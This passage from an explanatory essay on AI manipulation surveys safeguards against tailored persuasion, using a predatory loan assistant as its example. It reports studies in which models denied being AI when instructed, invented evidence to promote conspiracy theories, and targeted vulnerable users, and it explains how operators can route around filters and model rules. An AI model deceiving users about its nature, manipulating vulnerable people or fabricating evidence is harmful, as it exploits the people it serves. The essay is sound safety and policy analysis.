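Nearly every rule described so far depends on facts that only the company has, such as the other 199 messages and their scores.

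The law could require companies to record what each search was for, which messages it considered, what personal data it used and how it scored them. This would be cheap, because 200 messages of 200 words take up about 240 kilobytes, so the records of a million searches would fit on an ordinary hard drive. Auditors could then repeat the searches without the personal data to see how often the system chose a different message. They could also check whether the chosen messages tended to leave out cheaper loans, and whether this happened more often with people in financial trouble.

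The Digital Services Act is a partial model for oversight. It requires platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for independent audits every year and to give approved researchers access to data on certain risks. Most companies that offer an AI assistant are too small to be covered. An assistant's records of how it influences users would also be extremely sensitive, since they would show how to influence a million named people. Auditors would have to work with the records on secure systems, and the company would have to delete them after a fixed time.

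Logs of the candidate messages a system considered would not reveal tactics that an assistant learned in training, because it can write one effective message without generating alternatives. To audit such an assistant, auditors would need to know what the company rewarded during training, how the assistant's replies differ between users, and what results came from a randomly chosen group of users who got no tailoring. A company that expected to hand over those results would have good reason not to collect them, so the law would have to require it to run the comparison.

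## Safeguards in how systems are trained, designed and tested

An audit can find manipulation only after an assistant has learned it, but a company can try to prevent it earlier by changing what it rewards in training. The bluntest way, which Beth Barnes suggested in *Risks from AI persuasion*, is not to fine-tune models on naive customer feedback. If the loan company stopped rewarding its assistant for signatures, the assistant would no longer learn from them which tactics work on whom. But many useful systems have to learn from what people do. A video service, for example, could hardly recommend videos without knowing what its users watch. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to base rewards on people's reactions without rewarding the system for changing those people.

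### Penalising changes in what people want

A system that chooses what appears in someone's feed can raise engagement by showing her what she likes. It can also do so by gradually making her like things that are easier to supply. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried to remove the advantage of the second method. They used the same kind of lists as the recommender systems described earlier, u for a person's tastes and x for an item, and measured engagement by their product u·x. Then they trained the system on a sum of three such scores:

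reward = u(now)·x + ν₁ u(start)·x + ν₂ u(natural)·x

The first term is ordinary engagement, judged by the tastes the person has now, after using the system. The second judges the same item by her original tastes, and the third by the tastes she would have now if the feed had been random. The weights ν₁ and ν₂ determine how much the last two terms count. Changing her tastes raises the first term but lowers the other two.

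Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users whose tastes drifted towards whatever they expected to see. The table shows the total engagement with the items users chose, judged by each set of tastes:

| System | Current tastes | Starting tastes | Natural tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans ahead, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Considers only the next choice, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
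| Plans ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The first system does best on engagement, the usual measure, but the items it led users to choose had slightly negative value when judged by the tastes those users started with. The penalty largely fixed this but reduced engagement by 30 per cent. Carroll and colleagues call that reduction slight, but few companies would agree. They also designed the simulation so that changing people's tastes would be rewarded, so it shows that the penalty can work but not how much real systems need it.

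An operator that wants to manipulate people can set both weights to zero. To calculate the penalty, an honest operator needs a model that predicts how people would change under a system they have never used, and that model would be just as useful for changing them on purpose.

### Removing the reward for influence

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, proposed giving the system no credit for anything it achieves by changing the person. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what it should be like and easy to damage on purpose. Someone's political beliefs are an example, and so is a borrower's state of mind. Let Z(a) be her state of mind after message a, and let ā be some default message. The two ways of scoring a message are then:

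ordinary score of a = R(a, Z(a))

path-specific score of a = R(a, Z(ā))

R is the reward, which for the loan company is the chance that she accepts. The path-specific score uses the message the system is considering but the state of mind that the default message would have produced. Suppose the chances are:

| Message | If she is calm | If she is frightened |
|---|---|---|
| Clear explanation of the loan | 10% | 15% |
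| Warning that she may lose her job | 8% | 30% |

She is calm when she opens the app. The explanation would leave her calm, and the warning would frighten her. Under the ordinary score, the warning scores higher, at 30 per cent to the explanation's 10. With the explanation as the default, the system has to score both messages as if she were calm, and the explanation scores higher, at 10 per cent to the warning's 8.

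Suppose she was already frightened when she opened the app, and would still be frightened after the default message. The warning then has the higher score, 30 per cent to 15, even when the path-specific score is used. The method removes the system's incentive to frighten her but not its incentive to exploit a fear she already has. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that has to reach an ice cream before it melts, while a person blocks the short path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river. An agent trained with their method takes the long way round, but if the person has already fallen in, it takes the short path. They think people often want a machine to behave this way. It does little to protect the borrower, though, because tailoring consists largely of finding people who are already vulnerable to a particular message.

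Removing the incentive doesn't always remove the influence either. In a simulation of content recommendations, the method slowed the drift in users' tastes without meaningfully reducing accuracy. It didn't stop the drift, because the simulated users grew fonder of whatever they saw, and even random recommendations changed their tastes somewhat. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that their method is safe only where side effects are unlikely to be bad, and that this is hard to prove.

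#### The person without the influence

Both methods depend on a description of what the person would have been like without the system's influence, which nobody can observe. Her starting tastes are a poor substitute because people also change for good reasons, and learning something from the news shouldn't count as harm. A random feed is a better substitute, but it may still push people towards whatever is plentiful.

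For the loan assistant, the default could be saying nothing about loans, comparing the lender's loan fairly with the credit union's, or showing the lender's ordinary advertisement. If the default is silence and the user's beliefs count as delicate, the assistant gets no credit for correcting her mistake about interest rates. If the default is the advertisement, all of the advertisement's influence on her counts as natural. Choosing a default therefore requires someone to decide how much influence she should have been under, a judgment the formulas were meant to avoid.

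### What companies tell their models to do

Developers also write guidelines for how their models should behave and train the models to follow them. This mostly affects the last step, delivery. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its model Claude says Claude should not manipulate people. As a rough test, it says that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable sharing, or that would upset the person if she found out, "this is a red flag for manipulation". Companies that build products on Claude may restrict what it does for users but may not use it against them.

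The test would catch the assistant that mentions the broken car because the woman is frightened. It would probably miss the search. The loan company could ask Claude for two hundred honest descriptions of a loan, then use its own response model to choose among them. Claude would have nothing to be uncomfortable about, because the company exploits her when it selects the description, not when Claude writes it.

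Manipulation is also not among the constitution's seven hard constraints, which are things Claude must never do whatever its instructions, such as helping to build weapons capable of mass casualties. Anthropic leaves manipulation to Claude's judgement because the line between manipulation and legitimate influence can be complicated. That is reasonable, but it gives an operator more room to argue that a manipulative use is legitimate.

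OpenAI's equivalent, the *Model Spec* (2025), ruled out the use of the company's models for "targeted or scaled" manipulation. OpenAI's earlier *Sharing the latest Model Spec* told models to avoid "steering users with an agenda". *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that OpenAI wants its models to follow a chain of command, made up of the Model Spec and applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. Instructions from developers, here the loan company, rank above those from users, within limits that OpenAI sets. The woman's protection therefore depends on those limits and on how firmly the model keeps to them.

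Companies have separate frameworks for their models' most dangerous capabilities, and they disagree about whether to include persuasion. In April 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the capabilities its Preparedness Framework tracks. It said it would address persuasion through its Model Spec, by banning the use of its products for political campaigning, and by investigating misuse. That September, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, covering models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings, with severe harm as the likely result. A loan that costs each borrower an extra €57 would fall far below that threshold. These frameworks could delay the release of an extraordinarily persuasive model, but the experiments on tailoring give little reason to think that a lender needs one.

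### How well the rules hold

An operator can often find a model that will cooperate, as the tests with a hidden sales goal showed. The UK AI Security Institute has tested a simpler rule, that an AI should admit that it is an AI when asked. For *RealityTest* (2026), the institute collected 3,152 questions from people in 49 countries who had to work out whether they were talking to a machine. It then put the most direct questions to 17 text models and 6 speech models.

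When given no role to play, Claude Opus 4.6 said it was an AI close to 90 per cent of the time. When the researchers added one sentence telling it never to say so, the figure fell below 5 per cent. Across the six models tested this way, the rate fell to between 3 and 27 per cent. The researchers counted evasive answers as failures, so not all of the failures were lies. Anthropic's constitution forbids Claude from denying that it is an AI to someone who sincerely asks, but a model can dodge the question without quite breaking that rule.

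Instructing a model to disclose that it is an AI helps only a little if it has also been told not to. In *Disclosure By Design*, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) found that six text models told not to admit to being an AI still admitted it less than 1.5 per cent of the time. Adding an instruction always to disclose it when asked left the rate below 25 per cent. They suggest training models to resist instructions to hide that they are AIs, or adding a filter that detects when a user asks whether a model is an AI and ensures an honest answer, but they tested neither remedy.

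The borrower already knows that her budgeting assistant is an AI, so disclosure wouldn't help her much. The results matter to her because they show how little it can take for an operator to undo a model's good behavior. They also show that testers need the operator's instructions, because they can learn little about the product she uses from testing the model as its developer supplies it.

### Telling a model to be accurate

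Some good habits are harder to undo. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a language model, which had instructions to argue either for it or against it. In the first three experiments, the model was a version of GPT-4o. The table shows how far belief moved on a 100-point scale, and how many of the model's checkable claims were false when it argued for the theory:

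| Version of GPT-4o | Arguing for | Arguing against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

OpenAI's safeguards made almost no difference, but an instruction to be accurate made the model about 60 per cent less effective at promoting conspiracy theories and hardly changed how well it debunked them. The versions were tested in separate experiments, so the comparison is a little weaker than one based on random assignment, but the gap is large.

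Part of the reduction came from the 15 per cent of conversations in which the model didn't argue for the theory. In these, it often ended up arguing against the theory as the accurate facts accumulated, and belief fell by 14.4 points. When the model argued for the theory as instructed, it had 64 per cent of its usual effect. By a rough calculation, a little under half of the total reduction came from the conversations in which the model didn't argue for the theory, and the rest came from weaker arguments.

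In the fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues used four newer models and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in the theory by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. GPT-5.2 lowered belief by 14.0 points because it argued against the theory in most conversations where it was supposed to promote it. Developers can evidently build this kind of resistance into a capable model, but the developers of the other three had not.

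The limits of accuracy matter more for the loan. Even when the model had to be truthful, it still raised belief by 4.6 points, mainly by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context. Leaving out the credit union's rate works the same way. In the experiment, accurate facts tended to count against the conspiracy theories because about nine in ten of the theories were false. The accuracy instruction would lack that advantage with a lender, because "This loan would pay for your repair" is true. The instruction limits which messages the loan company can test and send, but it still allows plenty of true ones, and a company that wants to deceive people can leave the instruction out.

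Corrections worked even better. After the first experiment, a second conversation told people that the AI had misled them and rebutted its false claims. Belief dropped by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points lower than before the experiment began. This suggests that people don't cling to whatever a chatbot has just told them. But the correction came immediately, from researchers who knew which claims were false. A borrower who has signed a loan agreement gets no such conversation, and if everything she read was true, there are no false claims to rebut.

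### Testing for harm to a few people

A model that harms only the users it has learned to recognise can still score well on average, as in Williams and colleagues' experiment. Larger random tests can help, but they are expensive. If an assistant puts improper pressure on one user in a thousand, a test of 1,000 randomly chosen conversations has a 37 per cent chance of including none of these users, and reducing that chance to 5 per cent takes about 3,000 conversations. Even then, testers may see only one bad reply and take it for an ordinary mistake.

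It takes less work to ask the assistant the same thing twice, changing one detail about the user, and compare the replies. If it recommends the refund to a customer who is well off and the voucher to one who is short of money, a few dozen pairs of replies will show the difference. It is hard to know which detail to change, because a model can use something as arbitrary as a favourite colour. If testers try 1,000 details with the usual 5 per cent significance threshold, about 50 will look suspicious by chance. Repeating the test on those 50 with fresh conversations would leave two or three false alarms, which is manageable. But a model can also combine details in far more ways than anyone could test.

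Costello and colleagues' results suggest that a company could miss the people most at risk if it only checked its assistant separately for old and young users, or for left-wing and right-wing users. They estimated that the gap in belief between being argued towards a theory and being argued away from it was 17.5 points in the quarter of people who were hardest to move and 39.1 points in the quarter who were easiest. Age, race and politics didn't reliably predict how easily people were moved. Trust in AI did, and frequent users of AI were harder to move.

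Tests of this kind can detect how the assistant behaves when it responds to a user, whatever caused the behavior. They are of little use against an operator that fine-tunes its own system and lets nobody else examine it.

### Keeping the profile away from the operator

Engineers can also build safeguards into the product. For example, they can keep a person's profile on her own phone so that the operator can't build a model of her on its servers. Google tried something similar with advertising. Its Protected Audience system stored a user's interests in the Chrome browser and ran each ad auction there, but few companies adopted it, and Google announced in October 2025 that it would retire the system.

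Keeping the profile on the phone protects privacy better than it protects against manipulation. The loan company could send its response model and all two hundred phrasings to the phone, score them there against the private profile, and show her the highest-scoring one. The company would never learn that she was frightened, but its message would still exploit her fear. Keeping the profile on the phone also doesn't stop the company from learning from many people, since engineers can use federated learning to train a shared model across millions of phones without collecting the raw data.

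Letting users inspect a system's memory also addresses the modelling step. ChatGPT lets people read and delete its saved notes, though they have to think to look. Deleting a note doesn't help if the company keeps the conversation it came from, and an operator that wants to manipulate users could show them a harmless list of notes while using a different profile.

Separating advertising from conversation does more to address the motive. When OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in early 2026, it said that it would label them, keep them apart from the answers, and not let them influence what ChatGPT said. Under such a rule, the loan might still appear in a box beside the woman's budget, at the same bad moment and chosen with the same data. But she would recognise it as an ad, and she could ask the assistant whether a credit union would be cheaper. However, outsiders can't easily check whether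 ads are influencing the answers, and a company that depends on advertising has a continuing incentive to let them.

### An assistant that screens messages

People could also use AI to protect themselves from manipulation. Barnes suggested systems that distinguish manipulative content from useful information and filter what a person sees. Such an assistant could read the loan offer before the woman does, point out that it omits the credit union, or hold it until morning. It could also provide the kind of correction that Costello and colleagues found so effective.

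A determined operator would test its messages on the filter too. If the filter blocks nine messages in ten, regardless of how well they would work, an operator with 200 messages has 20 left and sends the best of those. By the formula for the gain from a search, with a fairly poor simulator (r = 0.3) and effects that vary by 2 points, its gain falls by only about a third, from 1.6 points to 1.1. A filter would reduce the gain more if it were especially good at catching the most effective manipulation, or if the operator couldn't obtain a copy of it.

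The larger problem is that the woman has to trust the filter. To identify what would exploit her, it needs data on when she is tired and what frightens her, which makes it the best digital twin anyone has of her. It also controls what she reads, and she can't see what it has removed. If a lender buys the company behind it, she is worse off than before. Barnes also worried that people might become locked in to an assistant they rely on for the news, and that even well-meant filtering could entrench their existing biases.

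The woman could reduce the risk by paying for the filter herself, so that nobody else's commission depends on it, or by running an open model on her own device. She could also compare the verdicts of two filters from companies with different owners. These steps wouldn't protect her from an assistant she confides in unless she also lets the filter read those conversations.

The table shows which of the four steps each safeguard interrupts. "Learning" means learning from many people's responses, including replies to earlier messages.

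| Safeguard | Step interrupted | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for changing preferences | Learning | Worked on simulated users (Carroll and colleagues) | Costs engagement and needs a baseline nobody can observe |
| Path-specific objective | Learning; simulated trials | Slowed drift in simulated users (Farquhar and colleagues) | Leaves existing weaknesses open to exploitation |
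| Company behaviour rules | Delivery | Models differ widely in how far they obey harmful instructions | The operator can run the search outside the model |
| Frontier safety frameworks | Release of the model, before any step | No direct evidence on tailoring | Concern only severe harm |
| Instruction to be accurate | Simulated trials; delivery | Cut the promotion of conspiracy theories by about 60% (Costello and colleagues) | True facts can mislead |
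| Correction afterwards | Effect of delivery | More than reversed the change in belief (Costello and colleagues) | Someone has to know what to correct |
| Admitting to being an AI | Delivery | One sentence cut it from near 90% to under 5% (*RealityTest*) | The operator can switch it off |
| Tests that compare users | Delivery | Revealed the use of money trouble to sell | Too many possible groups to check |
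| Profile on the device | Modelling one person | Little on persuasion | The response model can run there too |
| Inspectable memory | Modelling one person | Little on persuasion | The operator can keep another profile |
| Separate advertising | Delivery | Little on persuasion | Outsiders can't easily check it |
| Screening assistant | Delivery | Indirect, from corrections | The person has to trust it as well |
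| Legal measures: GDPR, AI Act, consumer law, duty of loyalty, audit records | All four, between them | Rulings and enforcement, not experiments | Most depend on facts that only the operator has |
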